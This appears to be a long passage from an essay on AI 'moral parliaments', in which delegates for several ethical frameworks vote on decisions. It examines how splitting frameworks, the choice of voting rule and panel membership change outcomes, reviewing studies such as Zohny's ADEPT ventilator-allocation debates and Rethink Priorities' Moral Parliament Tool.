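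A split into two versions would have produced a three-way tie. Other views can also gain from splitting. If Vertebrate Welfare had split in two while Human Welfare stayed whole, the linguine would have won with three approvals out of five. So the advantage goes to whichever view has the most elaborate literature, or the most determined supporters among the people drawing up the list.

One remedy is to divide the seats equally among families of views, then divide each family's seats among its members. This stops a view from gaining seats by splitting within its family, but someone has to draw the family boundaries. If the families are utilitarian and non-utilitarian, No Pork gets half the seats by itself. If the families are views that count only humans and views that object to some animal foods, Human Welfare gets half the seats instead.

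| How Kira's seats are divided | Pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her credences | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Equally among four views | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Equally, with Human Welfare split in three | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Half to utilitarian views, half to No Pork | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| Half to Human Welfare, half to the other three | 50% | 33% | 33% |

Each percentage is the share of seats held by views that permit that meal, so a row can add up to more than 100. Both ways of grouping the four views into families are sensible, but they give opposite results on the pie.

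Gustafsson and Torpman's definition would not help much here. An AI system that answers millions of people will meet far stranger cases than Tracy will, so its designers could almost never be certain that two versions of a theory will always agree. Nearly every version would count as a separate framework. This is harmless if seats are allotted by credence, but if every framework gets the same number of seats, a theory could gain seats by being split into versions.

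### Duplicate delegates and duplicate options

Plurality voting has a related weakness, because two similar candidates can divide their supporters and let a less popular rival win. Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) generalised the requirement that this should not happen. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins.

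Suppose the restaurant adds linguine with mussels to Kira's menu, and no delegate sees much difference between mussels and clams. If the 50 delegates who would have voted for linguine split evenly between the two linguine dishes, each dish gets 25 votes and the pie wins with 40. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding the second linguine could not have made the pie win.

Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. It fixes the result with the largest margin first, then the next largest, and skips any result that would contradict those already fixed. The 1987 version was independent of clones in all but a small range of cases. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed those exceptions with a particular method of breaking ties.

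Using ranked pairs would not protect a moral parliament from split frameworks, because Tideman's clones are things people vote for, and the frameworks in a moral parliament are the voters. Three copies of Human Welfare would cast three ballots, and a voting rule counts them the same way whether or not they came from one theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deal with this by weighting each theory's ballot by the person's credence in it, which restores the fixed total that Newberry and Ord's reply relies on. The clone criterion applies directly to frameworks only when people are voting on which frameworks to admit.

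Oddly, extra ballots don't always help. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a military commander, Jane, who has to get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C), or go in heavily armed and kill all the enemy soldiers (D). She divides her credence among five moral views. Expressed as seats in a parliament of 16, their rankings are:

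| View | Seats | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1 | C, D, B, A |

Under ranked pairs, D wins. If the thoroughgoing non-consequentialists get four more delegates, all with the same ranking, the parliament grows to 20 and the winner becomes B, which they like less than D.

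Ranked pairs is one of many voting rules under which an option must win if it beats every other option head to head. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cite a proof that, under any such rule, gaining identical supporters can give a view a worse result. They think this disqualifies all such rules for moral uncertainty, because more confidence in a theory should never make the result worse by that theory's own standard. They turn to the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

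Under the Borda rule, an extra delegate can't backfire in this way, but a duplicate option can change the winner. If 60 delegates prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, X wins by 60 points to 40. If a slightly worse copy of Y is then added, and every delegate ranks it just below Y, X gets 120 points and Y gets 140, so Y wins. A delegation that could not add seats might therefore add options instead. A designer choosing between the two rules has to decide which kind of duplication is more likely.

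### Credences that depend on the list

When one person's credences set the seats, fixing each family's total credence fully protects against splitting only if the person would report the same total however the list was written. There is evidence that people report different totals depending on how the list is written.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people's probability estimates lean towards an even spread over the possibilities a question lists. They suggest that people start by treating the listed possibilities as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis also showed it. The research concerned factual questions, so extending it to moral theories is an inference. I expect the bias to be at least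 as strong there, because people never find out whether the probability they gave a moral theory was too high.

A simple model shows what this could do to Kira. Let $b_i$ be the credence she would give view $i$ after full reflection, $n$ the number of views on the list, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards an even spread. The credence she reports is

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)b_i$$

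With the original four views, the two that permit linguine have a combined 50% whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the pie never exceeds 40%. Splitting Human Welfare into three brings the list to six entries. The three human-centred versions then have a combined $0.4 + 0.1\lambda$, and the two views that permit linguine have $0.5 - \lambda/6$. The pie overtakes the linguine when $\lambda$ is greater than 3/8. At $\lambda = 1/2$, it leads by 45% to about 42%.

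That is a strong pull, and a weaker one would leave the linguine ahead. But the human-centred views gain seats at any positive value of $\lambda$, even though the rule is working as designed, because the error enters before the count begins. Designers can check for it by asking the same people about two versions of the list and comparing the totals for each family. A difference in the totals doesn't show which list produced the better answer, though.

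### Can agreement reveal a duplicate?

If two frameworks give the same verdict on nearly everything, one of them may be redundant. Measuring how often they agree across a large number of cases would test this without requiring a philosophical theory of what counts as one framework.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports data of roughly this kind, though the aim was to combine several language models' moral judgements, not to find duplicates. GPT-4o mini wrote short, neutral summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Five language models then scored the behaviour in each summary from 0 to 1 under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. A statistical procedure combined the models' scores, giving more weight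 to models that separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour more reliably.

The combined scores for justice and virtue had the highest correlation, at about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Deontology and utilitarianism had the lowest, at about 0.55. Yuan and colleagues read the first figure as a sign that justice and virtue overlap, and the second as a sign of the familiar tension between deontology and utilitarianism.

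Both numbers may be unreliable. The prompt defined each theory in about a sentence and asked for all five scores together. A model that gives a low score for justice may then give a low score for virtue to keep its answer coherent, which would raise the correlation. The prompt also told the model to represent a wide range of people's thoughts and estimate how the public would see the behaviour, so all five scores may partly reflect a single estimate of public opinion.

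Random error has the opposite effect. One of the five models, Llama 2 13B, scored only about 40 out of 100 for agreement with the combined verdicts on both deontology and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues also compared combined verdicts with human judgements on 400 cases and found that they matched 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. That much random error could lower the correlation between the two theories even if a competent deontologist and a competent utilitarian would have agreed more often.

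Better models and separate prompts might fix these problems, but the choice of cases would still be a problem. The Reddit posts are about things like a cracked egg on the floor of a student kitchen and who should pay after a disappointing date. Under most moral theories, leaving the egg there is wrong. A parliament is mainly useful on questions where its members disagree, and those may be a tiny share of any collection of everyday cases. If two frameworks agreed on all 42,501 dilemmas and disagreed on 50 further questions about killing, they would still agree 99.9% of the time.

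Kira's two animal-welfare views show the danger of merging frameworks. Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare always agree when the only options are pork pie and curry, so a designer might reasonably merge them. But once linguine with clams is added to the menu, the result depends on which view the merged seat follows. With three views remaining and equal seats, the linguine wins by two approvals to one if the merged seat follows Vertebrate Welfare, and the curry wins by two to one if it follows Animal Welfare.

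Two views can also agree for different reasons. Animal Welfare and No Pork both reject Kira's pie, but if the kitchen could grow pork from cells without harming a pig, No Pork would still forbid it and Animal Welfare might not. Past verdicts on ordinary pork would not reveal this difference, so the designer would have to know each view's reasons.

Even with a perfect set of cases, someone has to choose how much agreement is enough to treat two frameworks as one. In the Reddit data, a cut-off of 0.8 would merge justice and virtue, while a cut-off of 0.85 would merge nothing. Cut-offs can also produce inconsistent groups. If framework A correlates with B at 0.85, and B with C at 0.85, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.445. A and B would then count as duplicates, as would B and C, even though A and C clearly differed. Gustafsson and Torpman's definition avoids this problem,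 because theories certain never to differ from a third theory are certain never to differ from each other, but it is so strict that it merges almost nothing.

A designer can still treat high agreement between two frameworks as a reason to examine them more closely and look for a case that divides them. Even thousands of shared verdicts can't show that the frameworks are the same, because one real disagreement would be enough to show that they are distinct. Whether a disagreement about clams is important enough to justify two seats is a separate question, and people who give weight to clams will answer it differently from people who don't.

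## How much do an AI parliament's decisions change when its members change?

Leaving out one of Kira's views or merging it with another could change her dinner. But her case has only four views and three dishes, so it can't show how often membership affects a parliament's decisions in practice. Researchers can test this by instructing language models to act as delegates, recording the decision, replacing some of the delegates and running the debate again.

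### Two panels and 32 ventilators

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, did this with a system called ADEPT and a problem from the Covid-19 pandemic. A hospital has 32 ventilators and 58 patients who need one, so 26 patients will go without. A panel has to choose one of four policies:

- Reassessment: ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive. Staff check every 48 hours and can move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's outlook has collapsed.
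- Tie-break lottery: staff rank patients by their chances and settle ties with a lottery that slightly favours people from deprived areas and health service staff.
- No withdrawal: staff allocate each ventilator once, by the patient's chances, and leave it in place unless treatment becomes futile.
- Essential workers: the same as reassessment, with extra points for essential workers.

The panel has six personas, each played by OpenAI's o3 language model and instructed to speak for one framework or stakeholder. A plain text file gives each persona its moral commitments, the questions it tends to ask and a reading list. The personas make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot, with one vote each.

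For the second debate, Zohny kept four personas and replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a Kantian deontologist and a legal specialist.

| Persona | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
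| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (absent) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (absent) |
| Kantian deontologist | (absent) | No withdrawal |
| Legal specialist | (absent) | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates. Zohny writes in his abstract that four continuing personas changed position, but his vote tables show only three changed votes. The disability-rights advocate voted for the lottery both times, so any change in its position must have been in its arguments.

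In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the study, Zohny writes that the choice of who is in the room "changes everything", even when the final policy stays the same. A patient waiting for a ventilator might disagree, since the same policy would apply to them either way. But the panels' reasons could matter later. If a new law protected doctors who move ventilators between patients, the nurse and the consequentialist on the second panel would lose one of their reasons for supporting the lottery, while the Catholic bioethicist on the first panel would keep theirs.

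The swap looks like a severe test of the lottery, because both departing personas had voted for it. The four who stayed were evenly split between the lottery and reassessment, so reassessment could have won four to two if both newcomers had supported it.

But Zohny replaced two opponents of withdrawing ventilators with two others, so it is no surprise that reassessment lost again. The outgoing Catholic bioethicist had worried that withdrawal comes too close to intentional killing, and the outgoing care ethicist also opposed it. Of the newcomers, the Kantian thought that duty forbids withdrawal, and the legal specialist thought it might be unlawful. Even if the four continuing personas had all kept their first votes, the lottery would have won with three votes, against two for reassessment and one for no withdrawal. Bringing in, say, a second utilitarian and a hospital manager short of beds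 would have tested the result more strongly.

### What the lawyer added

The nurse and the consequentialist changed their votes after the legal specialist argued that reassessment risked breaking British law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The consequentialist then counted lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust against the policy. Neither persona had to revise a moral belief, because the specialist had given them a new claim about the facts.

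The experiment therefore changed both whose values had votes and what the panel knew, or thought it knew. A lawyer who briefed the first panel without joining it might have changed the same two votes. If so, the lesson for a designer would be to give every panel good legal advice, and would have little to do with which frameworks deserve seats.

The advice also has to be right. Zohny reports that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist and gave unreliable figures for quality-adjusted life years, a standard measure of the benefit of treatment. An invented legal risk could change a panel's decision as easily as a real one.

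The virtue ethicist's change is harder to attribute to new facts. This persona switched from the lottery to no withdrawal, a policy that nobody on the first panel had supported, and was in a minority of two with the Kantian. The Kantian may have persuaded it. But virtue ethicists have no formula for ranking policies, so the persona might also have changed its answer if the original panel had been run again.

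Neither panel could bargain as Newberry and Ord describe, because the personas could not trade votes or amend a policy. Zohny suggests letting them do so in later versions. The options already included something close to a compromise, and if a panel had to invent its own, its decisions might depend much more on its members.

### One debate for each panel

Zohny held one debate for each of the two panels. He set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to 0.7. At that setting, the same six personas can argue and vote differently if they debate the same question again. One debate per panel is too few to tell how much of the difference between the panels came from changing the members and how much came from chance.

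An invented example shows how large the effect of chance could be. Suppose each continuing persona votes for its favourite policy in 80% of debates and for one particular alternative in the other 20%. Its votes in two debates with identical panels will then differ

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

of the time. If four such personas vote independently, at least three of them will change their votes in about 10% of repeats, although nobody has joined or left. If they vote for their favourites only 70% of the time, the figure is about 20%. Zohny's three changed votes may well be due to the new members, but chance could plausibly have produced them too.

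The agreement between the panels is just as uncertain. If each panel would choose the lottery in only half of its debates, both would still choose it a quarter of the time, so two matching results can't show that the policy would stay the same if the members changed.

ADEPT logs every prompt, argument and vote, so a reader can see that the nurse persona changed its vote after the lawyer's warning and gave the warning as its reason. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a human nurse's account would be, because a human could at least remember changing their mind. The persona's explanation is more generated text, and the persona might have voted for the lottery without the warning and given a different reason. Zohny calls ADEPT a laboratory for moral reasoning, and the obvious next experiment is to run the same two panels many more times.

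### Parliaments that calculate instead of debating

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how donors can do the most good, built a moral parliament without language models. *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduced it as a way for donors to divide money between charities when they are unsure about ethics. The tool calculates each worldview's preferences from numerical scores instead of holding debates, whose outcomes could vary by chance. A user can therefore change the members and see exactly how that affects the result.

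A worldview in the tool is a moral theory combined with values and an attitude to risk. It has scores from 0 to 1 under five headings: which creatures matter, whether present and future individuals matter equally, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes a life or a situation good, and how much risk is acceptable. The Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals or to pleasure and pain. It gives weight to justice and equity, and is strongly averse to risk. A hedonistic consequentialist gives each creature weight in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain.

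The 19 charities are hypothetical and have matching scores. One might give 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Each charity also has probabilities of success, failure and backfiring, and a scale, which is the value it would create if it succeeded and everything it did counted fully. The tool combines the two sets of scores into a value for each charity under each worldview. A charity for shrimp could have an enormous scale and still be worth nothing under a worldview that gives shrimp no weight.

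Rethink Priorities filled one parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Rethink Priorities gave two thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarian and the rest to worldviews further from utilitarianism. It then compared nine charities, three each working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. It kept the membership the same and changed only the rule for reaching a decision.

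| Decision rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | All three causes, with little for standard health charities |
| Moral Marketplace or Nash bargaining | The widest spread of charities |

Under the Moral Marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of the budget, and under Nash bargaining the worldviews can also make deals. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* classes the rules as democratic or non-democratic, and puts My Favourite Theory in the second group.

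The decision rule also determines how much a single seat matters. In a marketplace of 20 delegates, replacing one delegate always gives a different worldview control of 5% of the money. Under My Favourite Theory, the same replacement usually changes nothing, but it redirects the entire budget if it makes a different worldview the largest.

The survey answers also did not determine how the seats were filled, and another team could have used them to fill the parliament quite differently. Rethink Priorities gave many delegates to the worldview Egalitarianism, which was not among the survey's main categories, to represent people in the movement who focus on the treatment of animals. The survey also asked people which view they identified with most, so it could not capture each person's doubts.

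### When the facts matter more than the seats

One of the hypothetical charities, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis charity. It still does poorly in a parliament that represents every worldview equally, whether the parliament maximises expected choiceworthiness, bargains or uses approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger and kept the same delegates, the fund became a favourite under the first two rules but not under approval voting.

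That tenfold increase is well within the range of reasonable disagreement, because the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how long the future would last and how good it would be. Rethink Priorities concludes that, with the worldviews popular in effective altruism, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral ones. Its researchers could make an arts charity the top choice under nearly every worldview by raising its assumed scale enough. The exception was negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering.

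The scores involved a lot of judgement, and Rethink Priorities' staff spent many hours discussing them and found it hard to agree. They chose default scales that made each worldview rank the charities intuitively. That is sensible for a teaching tool, but it means the rankings partly reflect what the developers expected a Kantian or a utilitarian to prefer. The staff also warn that the method may not suit deontologists, who might ask whether an action is permissible instead of how much good it does, and might behave differently in a parliament.

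Clatterbuck (2025), in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, used the same method for public health. The parliament has six worldviews:

- Social Engineer: transform health systems to maximise the health of future societies.
- Rule of Rescue: help the people in the most immediate danger.
- Capabilities: give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish.
- Utilitarian: maximise wellbeing and minimise suffering.
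- Libertarian: let people make their own decisions about their health.
- Redress: make up for past injustices in healthcare.

Clatterbuck scored the frameworks on six questions, including whether to favour the worst-off, whether saving lives matters more than improving them, and how autonomy compares with wellbeing. Clatterbuck then used the same scores for decisions about infectious disease, maternal care and global health.

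With equal seats, maximising expected choiceworthiness gave a slight majority of the infectious disease budget to vaccine projects. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as well off as possible, moved money towards antiviral drugs, which two worldviews strongly favoured. When the parliament had to choose a single project, vaccine outreach won under both the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting. When Clatterbuck then added more utilitarians and social engineers, the vaccine projects' share grew. She describes such changes as predictable but perhaps smaller than expected.

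This is the closest thing to direct evidence that membership has a modest effect, but the test was weak in two ways. The reported change gave more seats to supporters of the projects that were already ahead. Adding delegates from the two worldviews that favoured antivirals would have been more likely to produce a new winner. Clatterbuck also assumed that all the projects would do roughly the same amount of good if one valued everything they did, which removed the factor that most affected the Cassandra Fund.

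The third reason for caution is mathematical. Let $S_k$ be the average score of project $k$ across the seats, and $b_k$ its share of the budget. If twice the money always does twice as much good, the parliament maximises

$$\sum_k S_k b_k$$

and the best allocation gives everything to the project with the highest average. A parliament that splits its money under this rule does so because the tool assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each extra pound does less good than the one before.

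Suppose vaccines average $S_V = 5.5$ and antivirals average $S_A = 4.5$, and a change of members moves these averages to 4.9 and 5.1. Without diminishing returns, the whole budget moves from vaccines to antivirals. If the good done grows with the square root of the money spent, vaccines' share is $S_V^2/(S_V^2+S_A^2)$, which falls only from 60% to 48%. Assuming diminishing returns can therefore make a parliament look insensitive to its members, and the infectious disease result made that assumption.

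In a related parliament that compared categories of recipient, shrimp won under both the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting. Rethink Priorities calls some of the assumptions behind that result contentious, including the probability that various animals are sentient. A designer who disputes those assumptions could replace every delegate without addressing the main source of disagreement.

### Panels of three theories

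Earlier researchers combined utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics in their systems but didn't test what happens when one theory is removed. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a parliament in which each delegate consists of three models. Each delegate's generator writes an answer that fits its theory. The other delegates' modifiers revise that answer in turn to bring it closer to their own theories without making it unacceptable to the rest. Evaluators score every final answer from 0 to 1 for its fit with each theory, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

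In one illustration, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, the utilitarian gives more to those who can help the group survive, and the virtue ethicist gives priority to those in need. After two rounds of revision, one answer gives everyone a basic portion, gives extra to those in need, and reserves the rest to reward useful work.

Ouwerx and colleagues only designed the full process, but they tested its evaluators by comparing scores from Claude, Bard and ChatGPT with scores that people had chosen for 20 questions and answers. The models' total squared error was between 35% and 72% lower when they saw 40 examples and scored each theory separately than when they saw no examples and gave one score for all three theories.

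Much of that improvement was guaranteed, because a model that could give only one score would do badly even if it understood all three theories perfectly. For example, when the question was whether a harmless lie is acceptable, the answer "no" had target scores of 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single score is their average, 0.63, which still produces a total squared error of 0.45. The 2023 test also involved no debate, voting or removal of members, so it can't show whether a parliament's decisions depend on its members.

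In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained separate language models for virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology, then combined them by maximising expected choiceworthiness with equal weights. On a set of everyday moral judgements, the combined system agreed with common sense 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the virtue ethics model alone, 76.5% for the utilitarian model and 71.5% for the deontological model.

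These figures give a lower limit on how much membership mattered. Each verdict was either right or wrong by the common-sense standard, so expanding a parliament from one deontologist to all three theories must have changed at least 10.8% of its verdicts. For a parliament of one virtue ethicist, the minimum is 5.2%. The real numbers could be higher, because some verdicts may have changed from right to wrong. Takeshita and colleagues didn't report results for pairs of theories, which would have shown what each member added to the other two.

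Higher agreement with common sense doesn't necessarily mean better moral judgement, because averaging three imperfect models tends to cancel out their separate errors even if none of them has learned its theory. The test also left out moral dilemmas, where the theories conflict most and the choice of members should matter most.

A more recent system identifies the moral theory reflected in a text but does not use theories to make decisions. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) collected 450 short accounts of moral problems, 30 for each of 15 theories, including Confucian virtue ethics, divine command theory and ethical egoism. Their software estimates how far an account reflects consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, with shares that add up to 1, and then picks one of the 15 theories. It picked the right one 88.89% of the time.

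The shares describe the reasoning in a case and don't give anyone power over the verdict. If that reasoning is 60% deontological, it doesn't follow that deontologists should hold 60% of the votes on the case. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't resolve conflicts between theories.

### Does a persona speak for its framework?

All six of Zohny's personas were the same model, o3, with different instructions, and Zohny acknowledges that the model may lean towards some conclusions. His panels may therefore have agreed partly because they shared a model. If o3 would favour the lottery without a persona, any panel built on it may tend towards the lottery too, and changing the members would change little except the arguments.

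Even moderate drift toward the model's own preference could decide the vote. If each of six personas has a 50% chance of falling back on that preference, it gets three votes on average from drift alone. With four policies on the ballot, three votes will often be enough to win.

Fulay and colleagues found that trustees drifted towards the model's own default on contested issues. Delegates in a moral parliament may drift too, because they have a similar freedom to judge when they apply a theory to cases its founders never discussed. Zohny could check for this by asking o3 to choose a ventilator policy without a persona.

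However, the instructions clearly had some effect. Both votes were split, and the Kantian preferred no withdrawal over the lottery. Drift towards a shared default can't easily explain why the virtue ethicist left the majority in the second debate. A panel can follow its frameworks in part, and it is still unclear how much of each vote comes from the instructions.

Measuring fidelity requires a standard for what each framework implies, and the existing standards are questionable. The people who chose the scores for the automated parliament gave lying to prevent harm 0.3 for virtue ethics on one question, but 0.6 on another where the person at risk was described as innocent. They also gave the view that eating meat is ethically permissible 0.7 for utilitarianism, on a question that mentioned animal suffering. Many utilitarians would choose a much lower number. An evaluator that reproduces these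 scores is faithful to one group's idea of utilitarianism, just as Kira's Human Welfare delegates are faithful to a version that her Animal Welfare delegates reject.

The training data for Takeshita and colleagues' utilitarian model has a similar fault. Crowdworkers judged the wellbeing of the person described in each sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. Three doctoral students in philosophy still judged that all 12 utilitarian outputs in their sample fit the theory, along with 13 of 15 deontological outputs and all 17 from virtue ethics. These were everyday cases, which are an easy test because someone with no theory would often give the same answer. Even so, the models in Yuan and colleagues' Reddit study matched human judgements far less often on equally ordinary cases.

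Software like that of Aijaz and colleagues might help by flagging a utilitarian persona whose arguments have begun to sound Kantian. But the way it identifies each theory also depends partly on a language model. DeepSeek V3 wrote some of the cases and supplied the scores for the three main schools, which the researchers treated as correct after checking the model's agreement with human annotators. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of 90 cases, or about six for each theory, which is too few to establish that the software can reliably recognise any one of them. It most often confused Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics with one another, and act utilitarianism with preference utilitarianism. A designer would need to distinguish such closely related views to decide whether they need separate seats.

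A persona can also represent its framework faithfully at first but drift from it during the debate. *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (2026) addresses this problem in a tutoring system with separate utilitarian and deontological agents. It hypothesizes that agents that retrieve material about their own identity will be less likely to slide into agreement or argue in circles. But it measures success by whether students who watch the debate produce more complex arguments than students taught by a single model, so a debate could succeed even if the utilitarian agent misrepresented utilitarianism.

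A persona sometimes has to change its position to stay faithful to its framework. A consequentialist who learns that a policy will lead to ruinous lawsuits, for example, ought to reconsider it. One way to distinguish reasoned change from agreeableness is to give the persona two messages of equal length and confidence, one with a relevant fact and the other with an irrelevant one. A faithful consequentialist should respond only to the first. Zohny also suggests peer review of the personas. Catholic bioethicists could read the Catholic persona's arguments, though they might disagree with one another about whether it had got the doctrine right.

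### What a convincing test would need

To measure the effect of membership, researchers would take how often two debates with different panels reach different decisions and subtract how often two debates with the same panel do. If one panel chooses the lottery in 90% of debates and another in 60%, two debates from different panels will disagree 42% of the time, and two from the same panel will disagree 33% of the time on average. The effect of membership is the difference, nine percentage points, but researchers who didn't repeat debates with the same panel would attribute all 42 points to it.

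With about 30 debates for each panel, researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a gap like that between 90% and 60%. Detecting smaller gaps would take many more debates. Researchers should also vary the order in which the personas speak and the policies appear, because either could affect a vote.

Comparing two panels is not enough to show how much membership affects decisions, even if each panel meets many times. A pool of 12 personas yields 924 different panels of six, and Zohny's swap shows that comparing one pair can mislead when the new members resemble those they replace. Drawing several panels at random from the pool would avoid this. Agreement across them could then serve as a limited safeguard against a badly chosen panel, although someone would still have to choose the pool, and any tradition missing from it would be missing from every panel.

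Each panel should have the same briefing on law and medicine, checked by people who know those subjects, so that a new member brings new values but not new facts. Researchers should run the panels on models from several companies and first ask each model for its own preference. If the lottery wins on every model, including those that would not have chosen it by default, a shared habit is less likely to explain the result. If the personas rank all the options instead of naming one, researchers can then count the same ballots under several voting rules. That would show whether changing the members matters more than changing the rule, which neither ADEPT nor Rethink Priorities' tool has settled.

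The cases should vary as much as the panels. Some should offer an obvious compromise and others should force a choice between frameworks, and researchers should choose them before seeing any votes. With 40 dilemmas, 50 panels, 30 repeats and three models, the experiment would take 180,000 debates. A smaller version could start with one panel and replace each of its six members in turn, giving seven panels including the original. With ten dilemmas and the same repeats and models, it would take 6,300 debates. This would show which single seats affect the outcome, but it would miss effects that depend on two members joining together, as the Kantian and the lawyer did on Zohny's second panel.

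## Can philosophers establish which frameworks deserve seats?

Even 180,000 debates could only show how much the choice of members matters, not which members a panel should have. Deciding that requires a standard for judging which frameworks to include and how to divide the seats. Moral philosophers are the obvious people to ask because they have spent their careers studying these theories. How they can help depends partly on whether there are moral facts to discover.

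### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold, roughly, that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, the true theory arguably deserves all 100 seats. But nobody knows for certain which theory is true, so the practical question is how much credence the evidence supports for each. Given the arguments so far, there may be a right credence in utilitarianism, even if utilitarianism itself is simply true or false.

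Many philosophers doubt that the evidence always determines a single rational credence. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey of philosophers that included this question. About 70% of those who answered it accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19% thought they can't. If the majority is right, Kira and a friend could know all the same arguments about pigs and both be rational, even if Kira gives Human Welfare 40% and the friend gives it 10%. The evidence would rule out some parliaments but leave many others.

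Even if only one set of credences is right, philosophers have no agreed way to find it. They often test a theory by comparing its verdicts with intuitions about particular cases. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Many people feel that pushing him would be wrong, and some philosophers count this against utilitarianism. A utilitarian can reply that the feeling is unreliable. About half of the philosophers in the survey rated intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods, but 29% rejected it or leaned against it. Philosophers who trust intuitions and those who don't will draw different credences from the same case, and they would need a method they both accept to settle which credences are right.

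### If there are none

In the same survey, 62% of the 1,719 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% towards anti-realism, and 12% gave another answer. If the anti-realists are right, it is less clear what a credence in a moral theory means, because a credence is the probability that something is correct. Its meaning would depend on which kind of anti-realism is true.

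Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts, so any theory that implies some act is wrong is false. If they are right, Kira should give no credence to any of her four views, and her parliament would have no members. She could ask which view would be most likely if one of them had to be true, but it is hard to see what could count as evidence.

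Constructivists think that moral facts depend on what people would accept after a suitable process of reflection. On this view, Kira's 40% is her estimate of the chance that the process would lead her to accept Human Welfare. She could be wrong about that, so her credences could still be more or less accurate. But the designers of an AI system that answers millions of people would have to decide whose reflection counts, because different people might reflect carefully and still accept different theories.

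Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing facts, so they might treat a credence as the strength of an attitude. Michael Smith objected in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002) that moral judgements vary both in how sure people are and in how much they think is at stake, and that the strength of a desire can't represent both. Kira might be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, but unsure whether eating pork is an atrocity. A moral parliament has to keep the two apart, because Kira's confidence in a view sets its number of delegates, while the stakes affect how hard they bargain. If credence were the strength of an attitude, views with higher stakes would get more seats for that reason alone, which is close to the fanaticism that the parliament is meant to prevent.

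Even if there are no moral facts, one list can still be better than another. Designers who admit utilitarianism because it has many followers, but leave out an equally popular religious tradition, are applying their own rule inconsistently. A list might also include a version of Kantianism that no Kantian would recognise, or depend on a mistake about whether fish feel pain. Philosophers are well placed to find such faults. But many lists without these faults would remain, each suited to different people's values, and a philosopher's preference among them would have no more authority than anyone else's.

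### A parliament made from a survey

Engineers who want to build something now can't wait for philosophers to agree. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), Kyle Bogosian argued that they should respond to the disagreement by building machines that are uncertain about morality. Such a machine would weigh several theories by its credence in each, so its engineers would not have to choose a single theory, but they would still need a source for the credences.

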